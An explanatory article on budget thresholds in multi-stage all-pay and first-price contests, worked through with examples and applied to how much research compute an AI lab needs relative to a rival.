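# Budget ratios in multi-stage contests and the compute an AI lab needs to keep pace with a rival

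## Contests in stages, budgets and compute

In a multi-stage contest, rivals spend limited resources over a series of rounds, and the first to win enough rounds wins the contest. Economists have studied such contests since the 1980s, at first as models of companies racing for a patent. Best-of-seven playoffs in sport and American presidential primaries, where candidates spend their campaign funds state by state, have the same form. The companies that develop the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also spend against one another over years, and much of that money goes on computing power, or compute. Contest theorists can calculate exactly how large a player's budget must be, relative to a rival's, to make victory certain. How far such a figure applies to an AI lab depends on how closely the labs' race resembles the contests in the theory.

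### One contest under two payment rules

Suppose Anna and Ben play a contest of up to three rounds, called stages, and the first to win two stages wins the contest. Each starts with a budget of 100. In each stage they bid in secret and the higher bid wins, with ties going to Anna. In the first stage, Anna bids 60 and Ben bids 50.

Anna wins the stage. In a first-price auction only the winner pays, so only Anna's budget shrinks, whereas in an all-pay auction both players lose what they bid.

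| | Budget at the start | Bid in stage one | Left under first-price rules | Left under all-pay rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Ben | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

*Budget-Constrained Multi-Battle Contests* (Cheng, Chen and Hon, 2018) treats the two rules as the ends of a scale. The loser forfeits a fraction of their bid, ranging from zero in a first-price auction to one in an all-pay auction. If the fraction were one half, Ben would have 75 left.

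Anna now needs one more win and Ben needs two. Under first-price rules, her first win was a mistake because she can no longer bid more than 40. Ben bids 41 in each of stages two and three and wins the contest with 18 left.

Under all-pay rules Ben has only 50, too little to bid 41 twice, but he can still beat Anna if he can predict her bid in stage two. He bids one more than she does, and because he began the stage with 10 more than she had, he has 9 more than she has for stage three. Anna can prevent this by being unpredictable, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether to bid 0 or 40. A small bid from Ben beats the 0 and loses to the 40. A bid of 41 beats the 40, but if Anna bids 0, Ben goes into stage three with 9 against her 40. No single bid of his covers both cases, so the coin toss gives Anna at least an even chance of winning the contest, and finer mixtures of bids improve her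 odds further.

A plan of this kind, which chooses among several bids at random with fixed probabilities, is a mixed strategy. *All-Pay Bidding Games on Graphs* (Avni, Ibsen-Jensen and Tkadlec, 2019) attributes the need for one to the payment rule. Under first-price rules only the winner pays, so the loser keeps its whole budget for the next stage. Under all-pay rules the loser also pays its bid and has that much less for later stages, so a player who expects to lose a stage prefers to bid close to zero.

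### A guarantee, a chance and a choice

It is easy to run together three different questions about Anna's budget.

One question is what budget would let Anna win whatever Ben does. At the start of stage two, under all-pay rules, the answer is 50, because she could bid all of it and Ben could not top it. For longer contests, Cheng and colleagues find the answer by assuming the worst case, in which the rival learns the player's bid before making his own. If bids must be whole dollars, the answer can be found by brute force. One draws every possible sequence of bids as a tree, marks each end of the tree as a win or a loss for Anna, and works back toward the start. A point where Anna chooses counts as a win for her if at least one of her bids leads to a win, and a point where Ben chooses counts as a win for her only if all of his bids do. The budget she needs is the smallest one for which the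 starting point counts as a win. The tree grows exponentially with the number of stages, which is one reason Cheng and colleagues turn to bids of any size, for which they can derive formulas.

Only the proportion between the budgets matters in these calculations. If both players had twice the budget and doubled every bid, the same player would win. Theorists therefore work with the budget ratio, one player's total budget divided by the rival's. The guarantee threshold is the smallest budget ratio with which a player can win whatever the rival does. At the start of stage two, Anna's ratio is 40/50, or 0.8, and her threshold is 1.

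A player whose budget is below the threshold can still win. Under the definition that Avni and colleagues use, being below the threshold means only that the rival has some strategy that wins with a probability above zero, and that probability may be small. Finding the chance of winning with a smaller budget takes a different method. In an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone, Ben may know the odds with which Anna picks each bid, but he does not see the bid itself. This assumes less about the rival than the worst case does, and is probably more realistic for companies that keep their research plans secret. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rival who cannot see the player's bids may overbid, and that the player may then win with less than the threshold.

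Neither the threshold nor the odds show how much a player would choose to spend. Suppose winning is worth 30 to Anna and she keeps whatever she does not bid. She will not put 40 into stage two, even though her budget allows it, because that is more than the prize is worth to her.

That last question matters only if leftover money is worth something, and models differ on whether it is. In the older economic models, including Harris and Vickers's 1985 model of a race and Konrad and Kovenock's 2009 work on multi-battle contests, a player maximizes the value of winning minus the amount spent, so unspent money keeps its full value. Cheng and colleagues, like Avni and colleagues, assume that money left at the end is worth nothing, or next to nothing. A basketball team, for example, has no use for fresh players after the last game of the playoffs. Cheng and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing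 that the value of final victory may be impossible to compare with the effort spent on it, or may be so large that the spending is negligible beside it. A player in such a contest will spend everything if it helps, and has to decide only when to spend it.

The idea of a limited resource with no other use is much older than these papers. In the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921, two commanders simultaneously divide their armies among several battlefields. In a multi-stage contest, by contrast, each player sees who won the last stage and how much both have left before bidding again.

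Leftover money can still have value when spending is limited. Kvasov's 2007 model of contests with limited resources, for example, sets firm budgets and counts unspent money as a gain. This matters for AI labs, which have limited budgets but can earn money from their resources in several ways.

### Compute and its uses

Compute is the capacity to carry out calculations. An AI lab gets it from specialized chips, which are housed by the thousands in data centers and draw electricity on the scale of a city. People in the industry measure a lab's compute in chips, watts or dollars, and there is no fixed rate for converting between them. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, uses a single unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip is rated to perform each second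 by the H100's 1,979 trillion. By this measure, Amazon's Trainium2 chip counts as about 0.66 of an H100, and Nvidia's newer GB200 as 2.53.

The newer chip also needs less power for the same work. Including its share of the surrounding equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts and a GB200 about 2,090. One gigawatt supports roughly 690,000 H100-equivalents in a data center of H100s and about 1.2 million in one of GB200s. Two labs with the same power supply can therefore have quite different amounts of compute. For scale, Epoch AI puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

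OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI mostly receive theirs from parent companies that own the chips and also use them for other work, such as choosing which advertisements to show. So a lab's budget may be set by rental contracts or by a parent company that can revise it.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a lab's compute into three uses. Serving customers means running finished models for the people and companies that pay to use them (inference). Capability research covers both the training of more powerful models and the search for better ways to build them. Safety research makes the models less likely to cause harm. All three compete for the same chips. Anthropic, in a filing that Gan cites, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that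 it can direct to any of its activities. But Epoch AI points out that when a cloud company sells access to a lab's model on its own platform, the lab may be unable to move that capacity into research.

Outsiders can see only part of how a lab divides its compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The estimate is part of an effort to make such figures public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things for the public to track. Westover and Sheffield think the boundary of capability work is too fuzzy to classify perfectly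 (*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, 2026). They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research.

If a race between labs is a contest in stages, a lab's bid is most naturally the compute it uses for capability research. The ratio between two labs' research compute can differ a good deal from the ratio between their totals. For example, a lab with 2 million H100-equivalents that uses 30% of them for capability research bids 600,000, the same as a lab with 1 million that uses 60%.

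Research spending resembles an all-pay bid because the lab that comes second has used up its compute too. It still has its chips, but it can't recover the computing time it spent on research. Most of that time doesn't go into the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the work that comes before those runs, which includes experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic data, tests of ideas, and whole models that the company never releases. Of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, only about a tenth went into the final runs of released models.

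AI competition differs from an auction in some ways. A lab that finishes second still has a model to sell and whatever its researchers learned, and its rivals may have learned something too. Denain and Wu list several ways a follower can skip experiments that the leader has already run, such as using publications and rumors or training on the leading model's output. One lab's spending on research can therefore make a rival's research cheaper, whereas in an auction Anna's bid never makes Ben's next bid cheaper.

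The other issue is whether unspent resources keep their value. Compute that a lab has not yet committed to research can keep its value, because the lab can use it to serve more customers or rent it out. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX rents some of its data-center capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI lab. A model in which unspent resources are worthless fits a lab only if its leaders value winning far more than anything else the chips could earn.

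### What a larger budget buys

Cheng and colleagues name research and development races among the applications of their model, and Avni and colleagues name patent races. Neither paper deals with AI labs. To apply a budget ratio to AI labs, one has to decide what counts as a stage, a bid and winning, and three lines of thought lead to different decisions.

On the budget-ratio view, a lab uses compute to win stages of the contest. A lab with enough compute relative to its rival can guarantee that it wins the contest, and a lab with less has a chance of winning that theorists can sometimes calculate. The guarantee has to hold against anything the rival can do with its compute, so it doesn't depend on what the rival wants.

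In models that build on Harris and Vickers, how hard a player competes depends on how many wins each side still needs and how much each values the prize. A small lead can matter more than a large budget, because a player who has fallen behind may stop spending with plenty of money left once the remaining chance of winning is no longer worth the expense.

In Gan's model, capability rises continuously, rather than in stages to be won, toward a milestone, which is a stated level of AI capability. Research compute determines how fast it rises, and each addition to compute speeds progress by less than the one before. The model includes a rival only as a limit on how late the lab may reach the milestone. If two labs advance this way side by side, the one with less compute reaches the milestone later, but that means losing the race only if arriving first is all that counts.

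The three differ on what extra research compute does for a lab that is already behind. It may let the lab win the next stage, go unspent because the lab has given up, or help the lab finish some months sooner without changing who finishes first.

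## The budget ratio that guarantees a win

If Anna and Ben have equal budgets under all-pay rules, Anna can improve her odds by being unpredictable, but she can't guarantee a win. Cheng and colleagues calculated how much larger her budget must be to guarantee one, and presented their work at a game theory congress in Maastricht in 2016.

The contest has a fixed number of stages. Each player knows the other's budget, and neither budget can grow. As before, Anna wins ties, leftover money is worthless, and in the worst case Ben sees Anna's bid before making his own.

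So in each stage, Ben bids slightly more than Anna if he wants to win and zero if he doesn't. He therefore never pays for a stage he loses, even under all-pay rules. Anna has to bid without knowing which he will do, so her bid must leave her with enough money in both cases.

### Before and after a stage

Let i be the number of wins Anna still needs and j the number Ben still needs. Let R(i, j) be Anna's guarantee threshold at that point under all-pay rules. Only the ratio of the budgets matters, so we can set Ben's budget to 1, and R(i, j) is then also the amount of money Anna needs. Suppose she bids r.

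- If Ben bids zero, Anna wins the stage. She has spent r, Ben still has 1, and she now needs R(i − 1, j). She must therefore have started with at least r + R(i − 1, j).
- If Ben outbids her, each of them has spent r, give or take the hair. Ben has 1 − r left, and Anna needs R(i, j − 1) times that amount. She must therefore have started with at least r + (1 − r) × R(i, j − 1).

Anna's budget has to cover the larger of these two sums. The first grows as she raises her bid. The second shrinks or stays the same, because a higher bid forces Ben to spend more if he wants the stage, and each unit he spends lowers what Anna needs later by at least one unit. Her cheapest safe bid is the one that makes the two sums equal:

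r = 1 − R(i − 1, j) / R(i, j − 1)

Adding this bid to what she needs after a win gives the recurrence, a rule that computes each threshold from those of shorter contests:

R(i, j) = R(i − 1, j) + 1 − R(i − 1, j) / R(i, j − 1)

The starting values come from two cases. If Anna needs only one more win, her threshold is 1, since she can bid everything and Ben can't outbid her. If Ben needs only one more win, Anna has to match his whole budget in every remaining stage. He can keep his money by bidding zero each time, so she must spend that amount i times and her threshold is i.

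From there one can fill in a table of thresholds, one entry at a time. Cheng and colleagues found that every entry fits a short formula:

R(i, j) = (i + j − 1) / j

The formula is easy to check. It gives R(i − 1, j) = (i + j − 2)/j and R(i, j − 1) = (i + j − 2)/(j − 1). Dividing the first by the second gives (j − 1)/j, so the bid r is 1/j. Adding r to R(i − 1, j) gives (i + j − 1)/j, which matches the formula for R(i, j).

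Avni and colleagues derived the same recurrence in 2019 for a wider class of games, including contests whose stages differ in importance. In their version the bids are sealed, so Ben can't see Anna's bid, but the threshold is the same because a guarantee has to hold even if he guesses her bid correctly.

### A contest to three wins

In an all-pay contest that goes to the first player with three wins, the formula gives a threshold of 5/3. If Ben has 300, Anna needs 500, and her opening bid should be 100, a third of his budget.

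| | Anna has | Ben has | Her ratio | Ratio she needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 300 | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| After Ben bids 0 and Anna wins | 400 | 300 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| After Ben bids just over 100 and wins | 400 | 200 | 2 | 2 |

Whatever Ben does, Anna is left with exactly enough. No other opening bid achieves this. If she bids 120 and Ben lets her win the stage, she has 380 left to his 300, a ratio of 1.27, but she needs 1.33. If she bids 80 and he outbids her, she has 420 left to his 220, a ratio of 1.91, but she needs 2.

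Her next bid is again 100 in both cases, since that is a third of 300 and half of 200. She keeps bidding 100 until the contest ends. It can last at most five stages, and 500 covers five bids of 100. To win, Ben would have to outbid her three times, which would take more than 300, and he has only 300.

The same argument explains the general formula. At most i + j − 1 stages remain before someone wins. If Anna bids 1/j of Ben's budget in each of them, his budget can't cover the j wins he needs. Her bids across all i + j − 1 stages total (i + j − 1)/j times Ben's budget.

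Ben does worse if he bids 50 in the first stage and loses. Anna then has 400 to his 250, a ratio of 1.6. This is well above the 4/3 she needs to guarantee a win, whatever Ben does later.

To bid this way, Anna divides her own budget by the largest number of stages that could remain and bids that amount each time. She needs to know Ben's budget only to tell in advance whether the plan is certain to work. She doesn't need to learn what he paid for a stage he won, because Cheng and colleagues let her assume that he paid only just more than her own bid, which is the worst case for her.

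Guarantees of this kind are older than the work on all-pay contests. *Richman Games*, a 1990s paper by Lazarus, Loeb and colleagues, studied games in which two players bid for the right to make the next move and the higher bidder pays the lower one. It proved that a player with more than a critical share of the money can force a win, even while announcing each bid beforehand and conceding every tie. It also gave a winning strategy for when this player doesn't know how much money the opponent has.

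Avni, Henzinger and Ibsen-Jensen (2018), in *Infinite-Duration Poorman-Bidding Games*, credit that early work with similar thresholds for first-price games in which the winner's payment leaves the game. The basic idea was therefore already some twenty years old when Cheng and colleagues wrote, though they may have been right in believing that nobody had done this style of budget-ratio analysis in the literature on multi-battle contests.

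Players also bid evenly in a model that looks for an equilibrium rather than a guaranteed win against a worst-case rival. In *Sequential Majoritarian Blotto Games*, Klumpp and Konrad (2018) give both players fixed budgets and make leftover money worthless, but let chance decide each stage, with better odds for whoever spends more. For a broad class of such contests, they find that both players divide their remaining money evenly over the stages that might still be played, whatever the score.

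In their model, a late stage is more likely to decide the contest, which is a reason to save money for it. But the contest may end before that stage, and the savings would then be wasted. These two effects cancel out. The published version, *The dynamics of majoritarian Blotto games* (Klumpp, Konrad and Solomon, 2019), has the same result. That result requires the odds to change smoothly with spending, so it doesn't cover an all-pay auction, in which even a slightly higher bid always wins. Anna's even bids in the first-to-three contest therefore rest on a separate argument.

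### What it costs to pay for lost stages

Under first-price rules Anna gets her bid back when she loses. If F(i, j) is her threshold under these rules, she needs r + F(i − 1, j) to still guarantee victory after winning the stage and (1 − r) × F(i, j − 1) after losing it. Setting the two equal gives F(i, j) = i/j. Her best bid is again 1/j of Ben's budget, but she pays it only for the i stages she has to win.

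At the start of a contest to k wins, i and j both equal k. The first-price threshold is therefore k/k = 1, however long the contest is. Anna can guarantee a win with a budget equal to her rival's because she wins ties.

Under all-pay rules the threshold is (2k − 1)/k, or 2 − 1/k. It is 1 for a single stage, 1.5 for a contest to two wins and 1.9 for a contest to ten. As k grows, it approaches 2 but never reaches it.

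The choice between the two rules changes only Anna's costs. Ben bids zero whenever he intends to lose, so under either rule he pays only for the stages he wins. Anna pays for her k wins, which cost her as much as Ben's whole budget, and under all-pay rules she also pays for up to k − 1 losing bids. In a long contest the losing bids can cost nearly as much as the winning ones, so she needs almost twice Ben's budget.

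Avni and colleagues found a similar difference in a version of tic-tac-toe in which the players bid for each move. To be sure of winning, the first player needs about 1.08 times the opponent's budget under a first-price rule in which the higher bidder pays the opponent, and about 1.65 times under all-pay rules.

Cheng and colleagues also give a recurrence for rules between first-price and all-pay, under which the loser forfeits a fixed fraction of the bid. With equal stages and a fraction of one half, the recurrence gives a threshold of 40/31, or about 1.29, for a contest to three wins, which is a little closer to the first-price figure of 1 than to the all-pay figure of 1.67.

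The all-pay rule also creates a wide range of budget ratios at which neither player can guarantee a win. In a contest to three wins, Anna needs at least 5/3 of Ben's budget to be sure of winning, and Ben needs more than 5/3 of hers. Neither is certain to win if Anna's budget is between 0.6 and 1.67 times Ben's. In a very long contest, the range widens to between about half and about twice Ben's budget.

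### Voidable stages

Cheng and colleagues also study a harsher version of the contest, in which Ben may declare a stage worthless before the bidding. They suggest that this version fits research races and election campaigns better, since a battle there can turn out to be "completely in vain". Letting Ben choose which stages are worthless assumes the worst case.

A voided stage still counts toward the fixed number of stages. After the last stage, the player who has won more stages wins the contest. If both have won the same number, Anna wins.

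Once Ben is ahead, he can void every remaining stage and win, so Anna must never fall behind. Whenever the score is level, she has to bid as much as Ben's entire remaining budget to be sure of winning the next stage. Voiding a stage while Anna is level or ahead doesn't help Ben, because it shortens the contest and never raises the budget she needs.

Ben has a budget of 100 in a three-stage contest with first-price rules. Anna bids 100 in the first stage and has to pay it, even though Ben bids zero. She is then one win ahead and needs only 50 more, because Ben can't outbid 50 twice. She needs 150 in all, compared with 100 if Ben couldn't void stages.

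Under all-pay rules she also begins by bidding 100, and Ben again bids zero. This time she needs another 100 for the second win, because if she had less, he could outbid her repeatedly while her money ran down. She therefore needs 200 in total, compared with 150 without voiding.

In longer contests, the same recurrences apply whenever Anna is ahead. When the score is level, her threshold is 1 plus what she needs after winning the next stage. At the start of a contest with 2k − 1 stages, the first-price threshold is therefore 3k/(k + 2), which rises toward 3 as k grows, and the all-pay threshold is 1 + 3(k − 1)/(k + 1), which rises toward 4.

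| Wins needed (k) | Equal stages, first-price | Equal stages, all-pay | Voidable stages, first-price | Voidable stages, all-pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.80 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.80 | 2.14 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.90 | 2.50 | 3.45 |
| Limit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Voidable stages also change how Anna should bid. With equal stages she spreads her money evenly. With voidable stages in a long contest, the formulas imply that she should bid as much as Ben's whole budget when the score is level, about a third of that amount when she is one win ahead, and about a sixth when she is two ahead. She bids the most for her first lead because it removes the danger of an immediate defeat. Under all-pay rules she needs about four times Ben's money at the start and about three times once she is one win ahead.

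Cheng and colleagues' proofs contain some slips. In the proof of the first-price formula for voidable stages, one line has j − 2 where it should have j + 2. One of the proofs for equal stages lets Ben set the value of a stage, which he can do only in the other version.

Neither slip affects the results, because all four formulas satisfy their recurrences. For example, with voidable stages, first-price rules and three wins needed, the recurrence gives a threshold of 4/5 once Anna is one win ahead. Her threshold at the start is therefore 1 + 4/5 = 9/5, which matches the formula 3k/(k + 2) at k = 3.

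A third slip does change some answers. Cheng and colleagues assume that both players need to win half the stages, rounded up. When the stages are equal, this is right only if the number of stages is odd. With four equal stages, Anna needs two wins, because a tied score is enough for her, but Ben needs three. Her all-pay threshold is therefore 4/3, rather than the 3/2 their rule gives.

### Losing by a bounded margin

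If Anna only wants to keep pace, she may accept a narrow defeat, and a smaller budget can guarantee that she does no worse.

Suppose there are T equal stages, the players contest all of them, and Anna wants to be sure of winning at least i. She fails only if Ben wins at least T − i + 1, so her goal is the same as winning a contest in which she needs i wins and he needs T − i + 1. For that contest, the formulas of Cheng and colleagues give a threshold of T/(T − i + 1) under all-pay rules and i/(T − i + 1) under first-price rules.

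Cheng and colleagues work out the bounded margin only for voidable stages and remark that equal stages are analogous. With equal stages, however, Ben needs more wins to beat Anna by a given margin. If he leads by five wins to three after eight of nine voidable stages, he can void the last one and win by two. If the stages are equal, Anna can still win the ninth and lose by only one. The table accounts for this difference in applying the two formulas to a contest of nine equal stages.

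| Wins Anna can be sure of | Worst final score for Anna | All-pay ratio | First-price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 2–7 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3–6 | 1.29 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 4–5 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 5–4 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 6–3 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| 7 | 7–2 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| 8 | 8–1 | 4.50 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 9–0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |

Under all-pay rules, a budget equal to Ben's guarantees Anna only one stage out of nine. If she bids a ninth of her money each time, Ben can outbid her eight times but not nine. With slightly less money than Ben, she isn't guaranteed any stages, because he can outbid her every time. Under first-price rules, half of Ben's budget guarantees her three stages, and an equal budget guarantees her the contest.

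Under all-pay rules, Anna needs 1.5 times Ben's budget to guarantee that she doesn't lose by more than one stage, and 1.8 times to guarantee a win. Most of the money she needs beyond Ben's budget to guarantee a win therefore goes toward ruling out a heavier defeat. If Ben can void stages, the ratios rise to 2 and 3, so guaranteeing a win takes a considerably larger budget than ruling out a heavier defeat.

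Under the all-pay formula, in a very long contest with equal stages, Anna can be sure of winning a share of the stages equal to 1 minus the inverse of her budget ratio. A ratio of 1.25 guarantees her about a fifth of the stages, 1.5 about a third, and 2 about half.

If AI labs' research compute worked like bids in such a contest, a lab that only matched its rival's compute would have almost no guaranteed stage wins. It might well win half the stages, but the rival could win nearly every stage if it guessed the lab's bids well or had information about them.

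### Using the ratio as a guide

A lab can compare its budget with a threshold by estimating only the two budgets, the number of stages and how much the loser of a stage forfeits. It doesn't have to estimate what winning is worth to either side, or whether the rival is bold, cautious or likely to give up. The guarantee also holds against a rival that makes mistakes, whereas an equilibrium strategy is a best response only to a rival that plays the equilibrium.

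This is an advantage when the prize is hard to value in money. In September 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of building too slowly was higher (Fortune, 2025). An economist predicting Meta's spending from the value of the prize would have to put a figure on the risk of building too slowly, but the threshold doesn't require one. Zuckerberg's remark supports only part of the model, though. He was weighing money against the danger of being late, so he doesn't regard unspent money as worthless, even if he thinks it matters less.

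With equal stages and all-pay rules, twice the rival's budget is enough for a contest of any length, so a lab can choose a sufficient budget without knowing the number of stages. It still needs some idea of the number to decide how much to bid in each stage. If it overestimates the number, its bids will be too low, and if it underestimates it, it will run out of money.

The most obvious limit is the restriction to two players. Cheng and colleagues expected contests with more players to be challenging and thought they might need other methods. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (Avni and Murra, 2026) is the first study of bidding games with three or more players, and one of its examples shows how a single ratio can fail.

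In the example, one player has 3 coins and needs to win at least one of two stages against two partners who have 8 coins between them. Bids are whole coins, and the winner of a stage pays the bid in equal shares to the other two players.

Whether the partners win depends on how their 8 coins are divided. If they have 4 each, they win. The first partner bids 4 and wins the first stage, which leaves the lone player with 5 coins and the second partner with 6. The second partner then bids 6 and wins the second stage. But if one partner starts with all 8 coins, the lone player wins, because that partner has to spend 4 on the first stage and is left with 4 against the lone player's 5.

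Something similar happens under all-pay rules. If Anna needs one win and faces a single rival with a budget of 100, she needs 100 as well. If she faces two rivals with 50 each, 50 is enough, because neither can spend more than that in the first stage. So a lab with several competitors can't just compare its compute with their total. It would have to know how the compute is divided, whether the competitors work together, and whether a win for one counts as a win for the others.

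The threshold is also based on a worst-case rival, so a lab below it may still be the favorite. It does not help two evenly matched labs choose a strategy either, because under all-pay rules neither can guarantee a win in a contest with more than one stage.

Finally, the model takes both budgets as given. If a lab raises its budget to 5/3 of its rival's, the rival can raise its own, and they can't both have 5/3 of the other's budget. Klumpp and Konrad extend their model to let the players choose their budgets before the first stage. When the players are evenly matched and the contest is long enough, each may spend nearly as much on building its budget as its chance of winning is worth. How much the players value the prize then matters after all, because it determines their budgets.

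## The chance of winning with a smaller budget

When bids are sealed and chosen at random, Anna can still win with a budget below her guarantee threshold. Her chance of winning is much harder to calculate than the threshold, and theorists have exact answers for only a few contests.

### Two wins in a row

Suppose Anna must win two all-pay stages in a row, so Ben needs to win only one. Her threshold is twice his budget. Lazarus and colleagues asked in 1999 what her chance of winning is below that threshold, and Avni and colleagues answered twenty years later.

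Suppose Ben has a budget of 1 and Anna has 1 + x, with x between 0 and 1. In the first stage Anna bids a, and Ben bids a smaller amount b. She wins the stage and has 1 + x − a left, while he has 1 − b. Both then bid everything in the second stage, so Anna wins again if she has at least as much left as Ben, which happens when a exceeds b by no more than x.

Each opening bid a therefore succeeds against bids by Ben from a − x to a, a band of width x. Ben wins the first stage if he bids above this band, and saves enough to win the second if he bids below it.

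Ben can bid anything from 0 to 1. If x = 0.4, covering that range takes three bands of width 0.4. Anna can bid 1, 0.6 or 0.2, each with a probability of one third. Her bid of 1 beats bids from 0.6 to 1, her bid of 0.6 beats bids from 0.2 to 0.6, and her bid of 0.2 beats anything lower. Whatever Ben bids, at least one of her three bids beats his, so she has at least a one-third chance of winning.

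Ben can make sure her chance is no higher than that. He opens with a bid of 0, 0.45 or 0.9, each with equal probability. These bids are more than 0.4 apart, so no opening bid by Anna can win the contest against more than one of them. The table shows who wins the contest for each pair of opening bids.

| | Ben bids 0 | Ben bids 0.45 | Ben bids 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna bids 1 | Ben | Ben | Anna |
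| Anna bids 0.6 | Ben | Anna | Ben |
| Anna bids 0.2 | Anna | Ben | Ben |

In general, Anna's chance of winning is one divided by the number of bands needed to cover Ben's range, so it rises in steps as her budget grows.

| Anna's budget, if Ben has 1 | Her chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 |
| Between 1.20 and 1.25 | 1/5 |
| Between 1.25 and 1.33 | 1/4 |
| Between 1.33 and 1.50 | 1/3 |
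| Between 1.50 and 2 | 1/2 |
| Above 2 | 1 |

Extra money raises Anna's chance of winning only if it takes her to the next step. Going from 1.55 to 1.95 doesn't change her chance, but going from 1.95 to 2.05 doubles it.

Under first-price rules, the chance of winning is either 0 or 1, with nothing in between. If Anna has less than 2, Ben can bid 1 in both stages, which he couldn't afford under all-pay rules, and she can't outbid him twice.

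Because Ben needs few wins, he can beat Anna more often than not with a smaller budget. With x = 0.4, he has about 71% of her budget and wins two times out of three.

### Longer contests

If Anna needs three wins in a row, her best plan can already require infinitely many possible bids. Avni and colleagues prove this for budgets of 1.25 and 1.

After winning the first stage, Anna still needs two wins in a row, and she is certain of them only if she has at least twice as much left as Ben. If she opens with 1, she keeps 0.25, which is enough if Ben bid at least 0.875. An opening bid of 0.875 is enough if he bid at least 0.8125, and an opening bid of 0.8125 is enough if he bid at least 0.78125. Each opening bid adds a range of Ben's bids half as wide as the one before, and the ranges approach 0.75 without reaching it. Any finite list of opening bids therefore leaves a gap just above 0.75, and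 Anna can improve her chance by adding a bid there.

Avni and colleagues therefore approximate the chances by rounding budgets and bids to a grid, with steps of 0.01 in their experiments. They start with the shortest contests and work up to longer ones. For each budget ratio, they make a table of Anna's possible bids against Ben's. Each entry is her chance of winning from the resulting position, which they have already calculated. They then use linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the best probability for each of her bids.

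The error has a known limit. Restricting Anna to the grid and giving Ben the ties can only lower her chance of winning, so her true chance is at least her chance on the grid. It is at most her chance on the grid with one extra step of budget for each stage. A contest to three wins has at most five stages, so with steps of 0.01 the upper limit is her chance on the grid with 0.05 more budget.

In the experiments, the upper and lower limits were very close. Computing them for a contest to five wins took at most ten minutes on a personal computer. If two labs' race followed all-pay rules, anyone who knew their research budgets and the number of stages could use this method to estimate the odds.

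The plots for longer contests look smooth, which suggests that the steps disappear and any extra money helps a little, but nobody has proved this. Avni and colleagues also leave open whether, in every all-pay contest, the best chance of winning Anna can secure equals the lowest chance Ben can hold her to.

### What secrecy is worth

In the contest for two wins in a row, Anna has a one-third chance with a budget of 1.4, but only because Ben can't see her opening bid. If he could, he would outbid anything below 1 and win at once. If she bid 1, he would bid nothing and win the second stage with 1 against her 0.4.

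Secrecy helps even more in a long contest. In *Infinite-Duration All-Pay Bidding Games*, Avni, Jecker and Žikelić (2020) calculate the long-run share of stages a player can secure in an all-pay contest that never ends. If Anna has twice Ben's budget, she can secure half the stages when he can predict her bids and three quarters when she bids at random.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose Anna can spend an average of 2 per stage and Ben an average of 1. She picks each bid at random between 0 and 4, with every amount equally likely. If Ben always bids 1, he wins a quarter of the stages. If he bids 2, he wins half the time, but he can afford that only in every other stage, so he still wins a quarter overall. However he spreads his money, he wins no more than a quarter of the stages on average. When the budgets are equal, the same method wins Anna half the stages instead of almost none.

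In a contest with a large but fixed number of stages, if Anna's budget is even slightly larger than Ben's, random bidding wins her more than half the stages on average. Over enough stages her luck evens out, so she is almost certain to win the contest. To be completely certain against a rival who sees her bids, she would need nearly twice his budget. Most of the extra money in the guarantee threshold for a long contest is therefore protection against such a rival.

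AI labs are probably somewhere in between. A lab may not even know its rival's research budget, whereas Anna and Ben have so far always known each other's.

*Bidding Graph Games with Partially-Observable Budgets* (Avni, Jecker and Žikelić, 2022) studies players who know only the probabilities of their rival's possible budgets. Under first-price rules, a player's chance of winning is the probability that the actual budgets put her above the threshold. Suppose Anna has 100 in a first-price contest to three wins, where she needs a budget equal to Ben's. There is a 70% chance that he has 80 and a 30% chance that he has 120. She plays as if he had 80 and wins 70% of the time. Finding out his budget wouldn't help her, because he can beat her if he has 120.

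Hidden budgets do matter when the aim is to win the largest possible share of an endless series of stages. Suppose, again under first-price rules, that Anna has a budget of 1 and Ben has either 1 or 3, with equal probability. If Anna knew Ben's budget, she could secure half the stages when it is 1 and a quarter when it is 3. If she prepares for 3, she gets a quarter in either case. If she prepares for 1, she gets half when she is right and possibly nothing when she is wrong, so her average may also be only a quarter.

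She can do better by splitting her budget in two. She uses about 0.66 to play against a rival with a budget of 1 and keeps the other 0.34 in case he spends more than that. This secures her about 27% of the stages on average.

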